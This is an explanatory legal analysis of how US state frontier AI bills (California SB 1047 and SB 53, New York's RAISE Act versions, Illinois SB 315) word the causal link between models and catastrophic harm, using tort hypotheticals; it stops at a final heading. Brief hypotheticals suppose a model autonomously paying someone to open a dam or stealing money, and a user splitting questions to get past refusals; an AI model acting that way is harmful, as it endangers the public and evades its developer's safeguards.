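# Causation language in US state frontier AI bills: from "caused or materially enabled" to "materially contribute"

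## What are these bills, and why does their causal wording matter?

Frontier AI bills are US state measures that put duties on the companies training the largest general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in the same trend. The three enacted laws deal with rare and very large harms, such as a biological weapon that kills dozens of people. They apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They mostly require disclosure. Developers must report serious incidents to a state office, and the biggest must also publish a plan for managing the worst risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly describes the laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks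 and incident reporting.

A law of this kind needs a rule for which harms are connected closely enough to a model, or to its developer's conduct, for the law to cover them. The required connection is the causal link. In 2024 California's legislators wrote "caused or materially enabled". By 2026 all three states had settled on "will materially contribute".

### Five texts in two years

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later. It would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers could not have released a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million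 of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill over concerns that it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology industry association CCIA.

New York legislators adopted the California phrase in their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which entered the Assembly in March 2025 and passed in June. AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, keeps the text in its entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The bill defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. It also bans deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

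California was the first state to enact one of these bills. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a way to protect the public while encouraging innovation. The central term changed from a harm to a risk. In the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "catastrophic risk" concerns a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property.

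Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the June wording, but her signature depended on a deal with lawmakers to amend it. Accounts from that month are therefore easy to misread. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* described the law as reflecting the negotiated changes, while noting that they were not yet part of the enacted text.

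Hochul signed the changes into law on 27 March 2026 as S8828. The bill repeals and replaces the 2025 article, effective 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the new law closely tracks SB 53, with a few important differences. New York adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

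So did Illinois. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it too takes effect at the start of 2027. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the California definition, and the summary of the signed law in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* has the same causal phrase. (The older phrase has not quite died out, since a sponsor reused it in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill to limit developers' liability.)

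| Text | Fate | Defined term | Causal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024, vetoed | Critical harm | "caused or materially enabled by a covered model", or by a copy or modified version of one |
| 2025 RAISE text (New York) | Passed June 2025, signed 19 December 2025, since replaced | Critical harm | "caused or materially enabled by" a large developer using, storing or releasing a frontier model; a further test, including "a substantial factor", where a person inflicts the harm |
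| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | what a developer does with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) "will materially contribute" to the harm |
| Amended RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 27 March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | same as SB 53 |

### Why the laws need a causal phrase

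An AI model seldom injures anyone directly. It produces text, code or commands, which usually cause harm only after a person acts on them or another program runs them. The developer, who trained the model and made it available, is a further step removed from the harm. Even a model that carries out a cyberattack unsupervised works through other people's software and machines.

Almost everything along such a chain contributes something. A man who releases a toxin in a railway station might have used a chatbot months earlier to polish an email to the landlord of the garage where he made the toxin, and later to learn why his first batches had failed. The chatbot helped both times, but few people would want the law to count the email. A catastrophe law that requires only a very loose link covers every crime whose perpetrator used a popular piece of software, while one that requires a very tight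 link might reach only models that act alone and miss the weapons cases its sponsors had in mind.

The choice of phrase also matters outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because other provisions of SB 53 rely on that term. A developer's published safety plan covers how it manages catastrophic risks, and the ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk. The periodic summaries that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services cover catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Part of the duty to report incidents also depends on the term. A harm that fails the causal test therefore falls outside all of these provisions.

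### Causation in tort law, with a broken lock

None of the five texts defines "cause", "materially enable" or "materially contribute". A judge interpreting these terms would probably start from tort law, under which injured people sue those who wronged them.

A hotel has known for two weeks that the lock on room 12 is broken. One night a burglar trying door handles finds that room open and goes in to steal. The guest wakes up, and he hits her. She sues the hotel. The hotel's position is similar to a developer's because nobody from the hotel touched her.

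Lawyers conventionally split her problem into two questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. One is *factual cause*, or whether the broken lock played a part in her injury. The standard test is whether it was a *but-for cause*, meaning something without which the harm would not have happened. The court imagines the same night with a working lock. If this burglar only enters rooms that open at a touch, he moves on, and the broken lock is a but-for cause. If he had a crowbar and wanted this guest in particular, he would have got in anyway, but the noise might have woken her in time to escape, and a jury would have to decide whether it would have. A harm can have several but-for causes. The burglar's decision to hit her is also one, and so is her decision to stay at this hotel.

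But-for reasoning gives odd answers when the harm could have happened in more than one way. Suppose a builder had carelessly left the balcony door of room 12 unlatched, and the burglar would have used it if the corridor door had been locked. The hotel can say that its lock made no difference, and the builder can say that nobody came in by the balcony, so on a strict but-for test neither caused the injury. Partly because of puzzles like this, some courts ask whether the conduct was a *substantial factor*, meaning it contributed more than trivially to the harm.

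How that test relates to but-for cause varies by state, and lawyers disagree about it. Weigand, a practising lawyer writing about Massachusetts, treats "but for" as the traditional basis of causation law and urges caution about replacing it entirely in cases with several causes. New York judges use very similar words to describe *proximate cause* instead. In *Scurry v. New York City Housing Authority*, a 2023 decision about broken locks in public housing, Chief Judge Wilson treated "a substantial cause" of the events as a proximate cause.

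The guest must also prove proximate cause, the legal limit on which consequences of a wrongful act a person answers for. Suppose she complains about the lock, moves to room 14, and a lamp falls on her there. Without the broken lock she would have been in room 12, so the but-for test is met. But locks aren't meant to protect guests from falling lamps, so she has no claim based on the lock, though she may have one based on the lamp. A section of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, reprinted in For The Defense's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (2010), limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Its drafters prefer the term "scope of liability". According to Open Casebook, a set of free teaching materials, this is because the issue is whether to hold the defendant responsible, and the link that matters is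 often not the nearest one in space or time.

The burglary is an *intervening act*, conduct by someone else that comes between the hotel's neglect and the harm. When an intervening act relieves the earlier actor of liability, lawyers call it a *superseding cause*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions under which a later person's act traditionally breaks the causal chain, and the burglar seems to meet them: he acted after the hotel did, freely, without coercion, and intending harm. But under the older *Restatement (Second)*, as Open Casebook notes, a crime is not a superseding cause if it was a foreseeable consequence of the carelessness, or if the likelihood of such a crime was the reason the conduct was careless. The hotel may therefore still be liable, since hotel doors have locks to keep burglars out.

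The answer could well change if the burglar took the guest's car keys and ran down a cyclist a day later, two towns away. The cyclist would be unhurt but for the broken lock, yet a court might still treat the driving as a superseding cause. The guest's own conduct can raise the same question. In a suit against Hilton Hotels, reproduced on FindLaw, New York judges refused to hold that a guest's failure to double-lock and chain her door automatically broke the causal link. Intervening acts are a central difficulty for AI because anyone who uses a model to help build a weapon is likely to be a deliberate criminal, like the burglar.

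### Looking back and looking forward

In the hotel case so far, the court looks back after the blow at one guest, one burglar and one night, and uses causal words to assign blame.

Suppose instead that a city rule requires every hotel to identify and manage any foreseeable risk that its locks will contribute to an injury. The manager has to apply the rule before anyone has broken in, so she has no particular burglar to investigate and no event to which she can apply the but-for test. She has to estimate how many locks are likely to be faulty, how often thieves work the street, and how much a repair would lower the odds of an injury. She can be right that the risk is serious even if no thief ever comes, and a court can later find that a lock caused an injury even though the risk had looked tiny beforehand. The evidence also differs, since a court will want the security footage and a manager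 will want the local burglary figures.

SB 1047 uses the same verbs for past and future harm. It defines critical harm as harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model, which describes something that has already happened. Its duties concern harm that might happen. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling" critical harm, and could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" such harm. One penalty clause returns to past harm and applies to "a violation that causes death" or other injury. The cause in that clause is the developer's breach of the law, and the clause does not mention what the model did. Similarly, the definition in the 2025 RAISE text describes harm that has already occurred, while the main duties concern the risk that it will occur.

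SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to a disaster. The first people to apply this definition are therefore the developer's own staff, who write a safety plan before anything has gone wrong. The definition also applies after harm has occurred, because developers must report critical safety incidents, which include harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law have the same clause.

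Read literally, that clause requires someone to decide, after a disaster, both whether the developer's activity contributed to the harm in the way the definition describes and whether the risk of that harm was foreseeable and material beforehand. Tort judges do something comparable. In *Scurry*, Wilson compared the danger that the broken locks had created with what the intruders went on to do, and left it to a jury to decide whether working locks would have stopped them. In the hotel example, the manager would have to report the assault only if she could have foreseen the risk on Monday. A freak injury could fall outside such a rule even if the broken lock had plainly caused it.

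## What did SB 1047 mean by "caused or materially enabled"?

The phrase comes from section 22602(g) of the enrolled bill, the final text that legislators sent to Governor Newsom. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines critical harm as any of four kinds of disaster "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". A derivative is, roughly, an unmodified copy of the model, an altered copy, or a copy built into other software. In this sentence, the model or its derivative causes or enables the harm, and there is no mention of the developer or the person using the model.

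The bill then lists three exclusions. Two deal with publicly available information and other software. The third, paragraph (g)(2)(C), removes harms "not caused or materially enabled by the developer's creation, storage, use, or release" of a model or derivative. A harm therefore had to be caused or materially enabled by both the model and the developer's own conduct.

The second test can seem like a formality because the list includes "creation". If a chatbot materially enabled an attack, the company that created it presumably did too. "Storage" seems to be included to cover theft, since a company that keeps a model on a badly guarded server may enable a harm without releasing anything.

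The test matters more when someone has modified the model. Suppose a company releases a model for anyone to download, and a stranger retrains a copy on data about pathogens until it can help with a weapon, then uses it in an attack. The retrained copy may well have materially enabled the attack. Whether the company's release of the original did too depends on how much of the danger came from the original and how much from the retraining. Without paragraph (C), the attack would have counted as a critical harm even if the original model had contributed nothing useful to it.

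(The bill is untidy on this point. Read literally, it treats a retrained copy as a derivative only if the retraining cost more than $10 million, which looks like a slip. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a sympathetic guide to the August text, describes any modified version as a derivative. On the literal reading, a harm done with a cheaply retrained copy could count only if the original model had itself caused or materially enabled it.)

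### What "enabled" adds and "materially" takes away

In the earlier toxin example, the man used a chatbot first for an email to his landlord and later to find out why his batches had failed.

If the bill had said only "caused", the developer could have argued that the man caused the deaths and the chatbot merely answered him. That defence might have failed, since the advice about the batches could also have been a but-for cause, but a lawyer could have argued it for years. "Enabled" largely removes the defence, because to enable something is to make another person able to do it. The word already implies that someone else acts, so the developer can't answer the claim by pointing to that person. The bill's list of harms also pairs doing something with helping someone else do it. Its cyberattack item covers a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack.

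The verb "enabled" may also cover cases that fail the but-for test. If the man would have worked out the fault himself after another month of failures, the attack would still have happened without the chatbot, only later. Many people would still say that the chatbot enabled it.

On its own, though, "enabled" could cover even the polished email, which helped the man keep the garage where he made the toxin. "Materially" is meant to exclude such contributions. It modifies only "enabled", so if a model caused a harm outright, there is no need to assess how large its contribution was.

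"Material" could refer either to the amount of help or to the difference it made. The chatbot might have written forty pages of sound instructions that the man already had in a textbook, or it might have corrected a single temperature in his notes and so rescued the whole project. Lawyers usually call a thing material when it matters to the result, as with a material fact or a material breach of contract. On that usage, the corrected temperature counts and the forty pages probably do not. A judge who went by the amount of help would reach the opposite conclusion.

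### How the wording changed during 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) has twelve versions of SB 1047, dated from 7 February to 3 September 2024. The earlier versions relied on an express comparison between a world with the model and a world without it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes this comparison in its analysis of the 20 March version, so it was in the bill by then.

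The full wording is in the California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024, when the bill's central term was "hazardous capability". A covered model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Even if a determined expert could have caused the harm without any AI, the model still had a hazardous capability if it made the work much easier.

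The comparison in the April text also excluded every covered model, not just the one under examination. A developer therefore could not have argued that a rival's covered model would have given the same advice and that its own made no difference.

The April wording also described harm that a person causes using the model as a tool. Developers could not release a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that "an individual may be able to use the hazardous capabilities" to cause a critical harm.

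The California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024 kept the comparison but changed its baseline. The test was now whether the harm would be much harder to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". Developers could claim this exemption, and so escape most of the bill's duties, by certifying that a model was harmless. The new baseline made some sense, because the hypothetical world still included the harmless models and lacked only the others. But it was also circular, because a model qualified for the exemption if it lacked a hazardous capability, and whether it had one now depended on which models qualified.

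Within the month, committee staff proposed replacing the comparison, in time for a hearing on 18 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that the bill might not have covered an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. Such an attack would need a great many victims to reach the bill's threshold, but the same reasoning applies to larger disasters. According to Wiener and the sponsors, the comparison was meant only for information that a model provides and that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore narrowed it to an exclusion for publicly accessible information, which it conceded was an imperfect solution.

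The committee proposed that the main definition cover harms "caused or enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". It reworded the release ban to match, to cover the risk that the model "can cause or enable a critical harm". Both sentences no longer mentioned the individual who used the model. They also no longer required any particular degree of contribution from the model, since "enabled" alone did not exclude the email to the landlord.

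"Materially" came in with the August amendments. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists a clarification that only harms "caused or materially enabled by a developer" were in scope. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. (In California, a sponsor is usually an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it.) The clarification corresponds to paragraph (C), which was not in the June proposal. Wiener's amendments appeared in print on 19 August, and a further version followed on 22 August. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) compares the 22 August text with the enrolled one, and both contain "caused or materially enabled" and all three exclusions.

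### The clause without "materially"

The drafters seem to have left "materially" out of Section 22603(a)(3)(C) by mistake. That provision required each developer's safety protocol to identify a testing procedure to evaluate whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. The provisions around it, including those on the protocol's protections, the duty to assess a model before release and the release ban, all include "materially".

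Judges tend to presume that legislators who use different words in neighbouring clauses mean different things. On that presumption, developers would have had to test for any enabling, however slight, while the release ban would have covered only material enabling. This reading could make sense, because a tester who looks only for material help has to decide in advance what counts as material, and it may be safer to look for all help and judge its importance afterwards.

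However, the definition of "critical harm" removes most of this difference, because it covers only harms that a covered model caused or materially enabled. A test for the risk of "enabling a critical harm" is therefore a test for the risk of enabling a harm that already meets the stricter standard. The definition also makes the bill's other clauses redundant, since they refer to materially enabling a harm that a model has materially enabled. The two standards still differ in a rather artificial case, where one covered model materially enables a disaster and a second model helps a little. On a literal reading, the second developer should have tested for the risk that its model would give such minor help.

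The omission is more likely an oversight. The June proposal had "causing or enabling" in the corresponding clause about tests, and whoever added "materially" throughout the bill in August could easily have missed that clause. The drafters were not careful with these verbs in June either. The committee's summary of the duty to assess models before release mentions only "causing" a critical harm. The missing "materially" does not support a strong conclusion, particularly as it changes only what a developer had to test for and does not affect the release ban.

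### Did the text contain the sponsors' explanation?

Calvin also explained the purpose of the August clarification. In his example, a bad actor modifies a safe covered model to be highly dangerous, but "could have just as easily made a dangerous model from scratch" and gained nothing by starting from the developer's. In Calvin's view, ordinary tort law would not treat that developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm. The amendment made clear that the bill was not meant to override that rule.

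The enrolled text does not mention building a model from scratch, and paragraph (C) contains no comparison of any kind, so the explanation has to rest on the verbs "caused" and "enabled." They support part of it, because a model that gave no help did not enable anything, on any reading of the word, and its developer would have been safe.

The text gives less support for the words "just as easily", because they could also describe a developer whose model gave real help that the bad actor could have replaced. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* has a similar idea. It predicts that under paragraph (C), judges would often look at whether the developer's act was a but-for cause. Either the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway, it says, or he would not have done so without the developer's activities.

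But the man with the toxin may have been perfectly able to find the answer to his problem in a university library, and might still have given up after the second failed batch if he hadn't had the chatbot. The but-for test depends on what he would have done, so if he would have given up, the chatbot is a cause of the deaths. If liability depends instead on whether he could have done it just as easily by other means, the developer is not liable.

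The enrolled text fits "would" better. The exclusion for public information already removes harms where an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information elsewhere, whether or not this particular person would have looked. If "materially enabled" already included that comparison, the exclusion would have been almost redundant. The drafting history also supports this reading. In June the committee struck out a general comparison because "just as easily" excused the maker of the robot, and it would be odd if legislators had restored it two months later through the word "materially". The bill also ended with an instruction to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, so a judge would have had little reason to read in an unwritten defence for developers.

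Calvin's narrower point is still correct. Paragraph (C) separates the danger in a modified model from the original developer's contribution, and a developer whose work added nothing could have relied on that paragraph. His exact example would seldom have arisen, because a covered model cost more than $100 million to train and few criminals could train their own just as easily. A more realistic bad actor needed only a small specialised model and happened to start from a large general one.

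Neither account deals with rival models. Suppose two companies offer equally capable chatbots and the man uses the first. Its developer can say that he would otherwise have used the second, and the second developer can say that he never used its chatbot. As with the hotel's broken lock and the builder's unlatched balcony door, a strict but-for test would find that neither company enabled anything. The April text ruled out this argument by removing all covered models from the comparison. The public-information exclusion also rules it out, because it covers only information from sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". Paragraph (C) has no such wording. A judge could have filled the gap by treating each developer's release as material in its own right, but the text offered no support for doing so.

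### The argument over general-purpose tools

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June, the Chamber argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm" and should not default automatically to a developer who could not foresee, let alone block, every conceivable use. The Chamber was objecting to the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, which it feared would stop companies from releasing models openly. But the argument applies at least as strongly to "enabled".

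The same advice may help either a chemistry student or a poisoner fix a failed synthesis. The developer does not choose who gets the advice and may never learn that either user exists. The word "materially" does not solve this problem. A more useful general-purpose model more materially enables whatever its users are trying to do, so a developer could reasonably complain that the causal phrase measured how good its product was.

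Wiener and the sponsors replied mainly by changing the standard of care. The bill required reasonable care against unreasonable risks, where parts of it had demanded "reasonable assurance" until August. It banned releasing a model only if such a risk was present, and it did not make it unlawful to enable a critical harm. Calvin explained the change to reasonable care by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that developers already had to take reasonable care under tort law and that the bill merely made the duty clearer. In the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee had listed as existing law section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care.

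This is a good answer to the complaint that developers cannot foresee everything. Some critics made a much stronger complaint, which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes as common, that developers would have to prove or guarantee the safety of "every possible use" of a model. Opposing researchers at Caltech called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that nobody could achieve it, but called it a misrepresentation to say the bill required it. The drafts support Brookings, since even before the August changes, the California Legislature's June text provided that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

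The sponsors conceded much less on the Chamber's other point, that blame belongs to the person who meant to do harm. Calvin said a developer would be liable only if its model "materially enabled the malicious actor", so a developer could still be liable for a disaster that someone else deliberately caused. The purpose of "enabled" was to make this possible. Applied generally, the Chamber's principle would also excuse the hotel with the broken lock because the burglar intended the harm, but tort law does not excuse the hotel for that reason.

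The hotel comparison is too favorable to the bill, though. A door lock has one purpose, and a hotel that neglects it knows what sort of person may come in, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, almost all of them harmless. The bill therefore limited its duties to a short list of catastrophes and required developers to test for those, so that they would at least know which dangers to look for. The causal phrase leaves open the fair question of whether tests could reveal those dangers reliably enough.

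An earlier version of the bill could have done more to help a developer show who was to blame. The April text required developers to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that a critical harm could be traced both to the model and to "any user responsible for those actions". The enrolled bill kept a duty to take reasonable care to make harms traceable to models, but dropped the requirement to make them traceable to users.

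## How did the first RAISE Act treat harm done by a person?

New York's legislators borrowed California's phrase "caused or materially enabled" but applied it to the developer's conduct. California's SB 1047 had applied it to the model and dealt with the developer's part in the harm through a separate exclusion. The bill that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has a single test. Death or serious injury to 100 people, or $1 billion of damage, is critical harm only if a large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model caused or materially enabled it.

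The harm must also come about in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, with "no meaningful human intervention", does something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. In the first case, a person nearly always causes the harm directly. That can also happen in the second, because the crimes include soliciting or aiding a crime. For example, an AI agent that, acting on its own, pays a man to open the gates of a dam would qualify, even though the man floods the town.

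The definition ends with a sentence about harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", a term the bill leaves undefined. Such harm does not count as the result of a developer's activities unless three conditions are met. The activities must have been "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm", and the person's conduct must have been "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them. The third condition is that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated something, but the sentence does not make clear what. Because the sentence is worded as "not ... unless", these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the developer's activities must also have caused or materially enabled the harm.

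### What the conditions add to "materially enabled"

Suppose the man with the toxin kills 120 people at the railway station, and the chatbot's advice about his failed batches materially enabled him to do it.

The substantial-factor condition changes the least. The email to his landlord fails it, but had already failed "materially". The two tests could still give different results, because "enabled" concerns what the man became able to do, while "substantial factor" concerns how much the help mattered among everything that led to the deaths. If he also had a trained chemist as an accomplice, a rented laboratory and two years of practice, a court might find that one corrected temperature enabled the attack but was too small a part of it to be substantial. If "substantial" only means more than trivial, the correction passes. New York judges also use nearly the same words for proximate cause,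 so the condition may involve more than a question of fact.

The foreseeability condition adds a real limit, because a model can materially enable a harm that nobody foresaw. Perhaps the developer had tested for every known toxin, but the man got this one from an industrial process that no chemist had thought dangerous. Those deaths could still be a critical harm under SB 1047's definition, with the developer arguing in its defence that it had taken reasonable care, but they would not be a critical harm under New York's. How much the condition excludes depends largely on how specific the foresight has to be. No developer could foresee this man at this station, but one with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that somebody will ask for help with a poison. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of event was foreseeable. If they required foresight of the particular event, the condition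 would exclude almost every harm.

The last condition protects a developer that could not reasonably have done better. For example, the model might refuse questions about toxins, and the man might get around this by splitting his project into forty innocent questions spread over several months and several accounts. If no reasonable filter would have connected the questions, the deaths are not critical harm, even though the model enabled them and the developer had long expected somebody to try.

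The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause reading from June 2025, read these tests together as a robust way of saying "if you trigger this provision you screwed up". He supported the bill and meant this as reassurance. His reading is about right for harm done by a person, but wrong for crimes the model commits without human intervention, because the extra sentence does not apply to them. If a model stole a billion dollars unprompted, the theft would still count as a critical harm even if the developer had taken every sensible precaution.

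### From "easier or more likely" to a small negligence case

The bill had a sentence about intervening people from the start, but with a different test. Harm inflicted by a person counted if the developer's activities "made it substantially easier or more likely for the actor to inflict such harm". MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) quotes this sentence from the version that Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced on 5 March 2025. The Senate's first print of 27 March matches it, and has the same title as the final print (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)).

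| | March 2025 prints | June 2025 print |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's conduct | "creation, use, storage, or release" | "use, storage, or release" |
| Human role in the model's own crimes | "limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human intervention" |
| Harm inflicted by a person counts only if | the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" | the activities were a substantial factor, the conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated it |

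Legislators added the new wording in one of two rounds of amendment. According to Open States' *A 6453* (2025), the Assembly reprinted its bill on 16 May and 9 June, and Open States dates the Senate's reprints to 3 and 9 June. The three conditions were therefore in place by 9 June, three days before both houses passed the bill.

Bores explained the earlier version in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, recorded while the bill still required outside audits. He said a developer would not be liable if its language model gave him the same high-level overview of how to build a nuclear weapon that he could find on Google. He said the bill was for cases "when you're making a material difference in the ability to do that".

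His explanation fits the March wording well, because advice that anyone can find with a search engine makes an attack no easier. It fits the June wording less well, because that print dropped "easier or more likely". Neither New York print has SB 1047's express exclusion for publicly accessible information, so under the June wording a developer arguing that the advice was already on Google would have to rely on "materially" and "substantial". If the man actually followed the chatbot's advice, a jury could find that it was a substantial factor in the deaths even if he could have found it elsewhere.

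Under the March wording, a developer could also have argued that its activities made nothing easier, since a rival's equally good chatbot was readily available. "Substantial factor" weakens that argument, because courts adopted the test partly for cases like the hotel's unlatched balcony door. The amendments therefore gave developers two new protections but also removed a comparison that could have helped them.

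The second of those protections, preventability, is an odd part of a definition of harm. In a negligence case, a court asks separately whether the defendant took reasonable care and whether its carelessness led to the injury. The bill already covered reasonable care in section 1421, which requires "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and bans deploying a model that would create such a risk. When the interviewer asked how a company could know which risks were unreasonable, Bores gave what he called the "totally unsatisfying answer" that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do. He was talking about the deployment ban, not the definition.

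By June the definition included most of the elements of a negligence case. The guest suing the hotel would have to show that the broken lock played a part in her injury, that a burglary was foreseeable, and that a reasonable hotel would have repaired the lock. The New York sentence has the same three elements in the same order. "Alternative design" comes from product liability, where injured people often try to prove that a manufacturer could have sold a safer version of the product. The most likely explanation is that the drafters wanted to answer the objection California's Chamber of Commerce had made to SB 1047, that blame belongs to the user who meant to do harm. Tort law already had a developed answer to that objection, and the drafters copied most of it. But courts use that answer to decide who pays for an injury, while the New York bill gave injured people no right to sue under it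 and used the test to define which disasters it covered.

### What goes wrong when care is part of the definition

One result was an awkward reporting duty. A large developer had 72 hours to disclose a "safety incident", which included any known critical harm, and explain why it qualified. After the attack at the station, the developer would have had to tell the attorney general in writing that its activities were a substantial factor in 120 deaths, that it could have foreseen them, and that reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced them. Few lawyers would let a client make that admission. The developer could instead have reported the attack as "unauthorized use" of its model, if the attack showed an increased risk of critical harm, but it would then have been describing the same possible failure as a risk of future harm.

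The effect on the deployment ban is stranger, because the developer's legal position gets safer as misuse becomes harder to prevent. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is very good at designing pathogens, and anyone can then strip out its safeguards. If no design, security measure or protocol could reasonably stop people from misusing the model, the harm they do with it does not count as critical harm, so publishing it creates no risk of critical harm under the bill.

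A judge could avoid this result by treating the decision to withhold a model, or to offer it only to vetted customers, as a safety protocol. That seems the better reading, since a ban on deployment makes sense only if a developer can take the precaution of not deploying. But the judge would have to infer this reading, because the sentence lists "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols" and does not mention withholding the model.

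### How likely is "probable"?

The word "probable" raises a similar difficulty. In ordinary speech, a probable event is more likely than not, while a foreseeable one may be unlikely. Suppose a developer's own tests suggest a one-in-fifty chance that somebody will use its new model to kill thousands of people within a year. Those deaths would be foreseeable but not probable in the ordinary sense. If the bill uses "probable" in that sense, they would not be critical harm even if they happened, so the developer could release the model without breaking the ban. For harm by human attackers, the ban would then apply only to models that were more likely than not to lead to mass murder.

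The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that. They listed weapons first among the routes to critical harm, and they required developers to describe protections against misuse "including by sophisticated actors", which Bores said meant hostile states. Judges in negligence cases have also long used "natural and probable consequence" to mean little more than what a sensible person would have foreseen. For example, hotels have to fix their locks even though a burglary is improbable on any given night.

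Even so, a defence lawyer could have argued that the words after "reasonably foreseeable" set a stricter test, since courts are reluctant to treat added words as meaningless. A judge might have compromised by requiring a serious and fairly specific risk, without requiring a probability above one half. The bill did not specify the level of risk required.

### Loose joints in the sentence

Grammatically, the requirement that something "could have" been reasonably prevented or mitigated applies to the nearest subject, the intervening person's conduct. It makes more sense applied to the harm, because people do not normally mitigate conduct. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, and Zvi Mowshowitz both paraphrased it as applying to the harm. The choice would matter if the developer could not have stopped the man from releasing his toxin but could have noticed his questions and warned the police in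 time to clear half the station. The developer could then have mitigated the harm but not, strictly speaking, the conduct.

The sentence also doesn't specify whose security measures count, though the surrounding words make it fairly clear that the drafters meant the developer's own. Read literally, "security measures" could include bag searches at a railway station, and a developer would then be worse off because the railway company had been careless.

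A more serious mismatch is between "deemed to result from" and the rest of the definition. Critical harm is harm that a developer's use, storage or release "caused or materially enabled", but the extra sentence concerns harm that results from a developer's "activities". An attorney general could argue that the poisoning is a critical harm because the chatbot materially enabled it, whether or not it also "resulted from" the developer's activities. The argument would probably have failed, because nothing else in the bill depends on whether a harm results from a developer's activities, so the extra sentence would have had no effect unless it limited the definition.

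"Activities" is also broader than "use, storage, or release". It would naturally include training, which the drafters had just removed from the main test by deleting "creation". A harm could therefore meet the substantial-factor condition because of how the company trained its model, but the rest of the definition would still require use, storage or release. In practice that requirement would nearly always be met, since a model is unlikely to hurt anyone unless someone stores, uses or releases it.

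### How people read it

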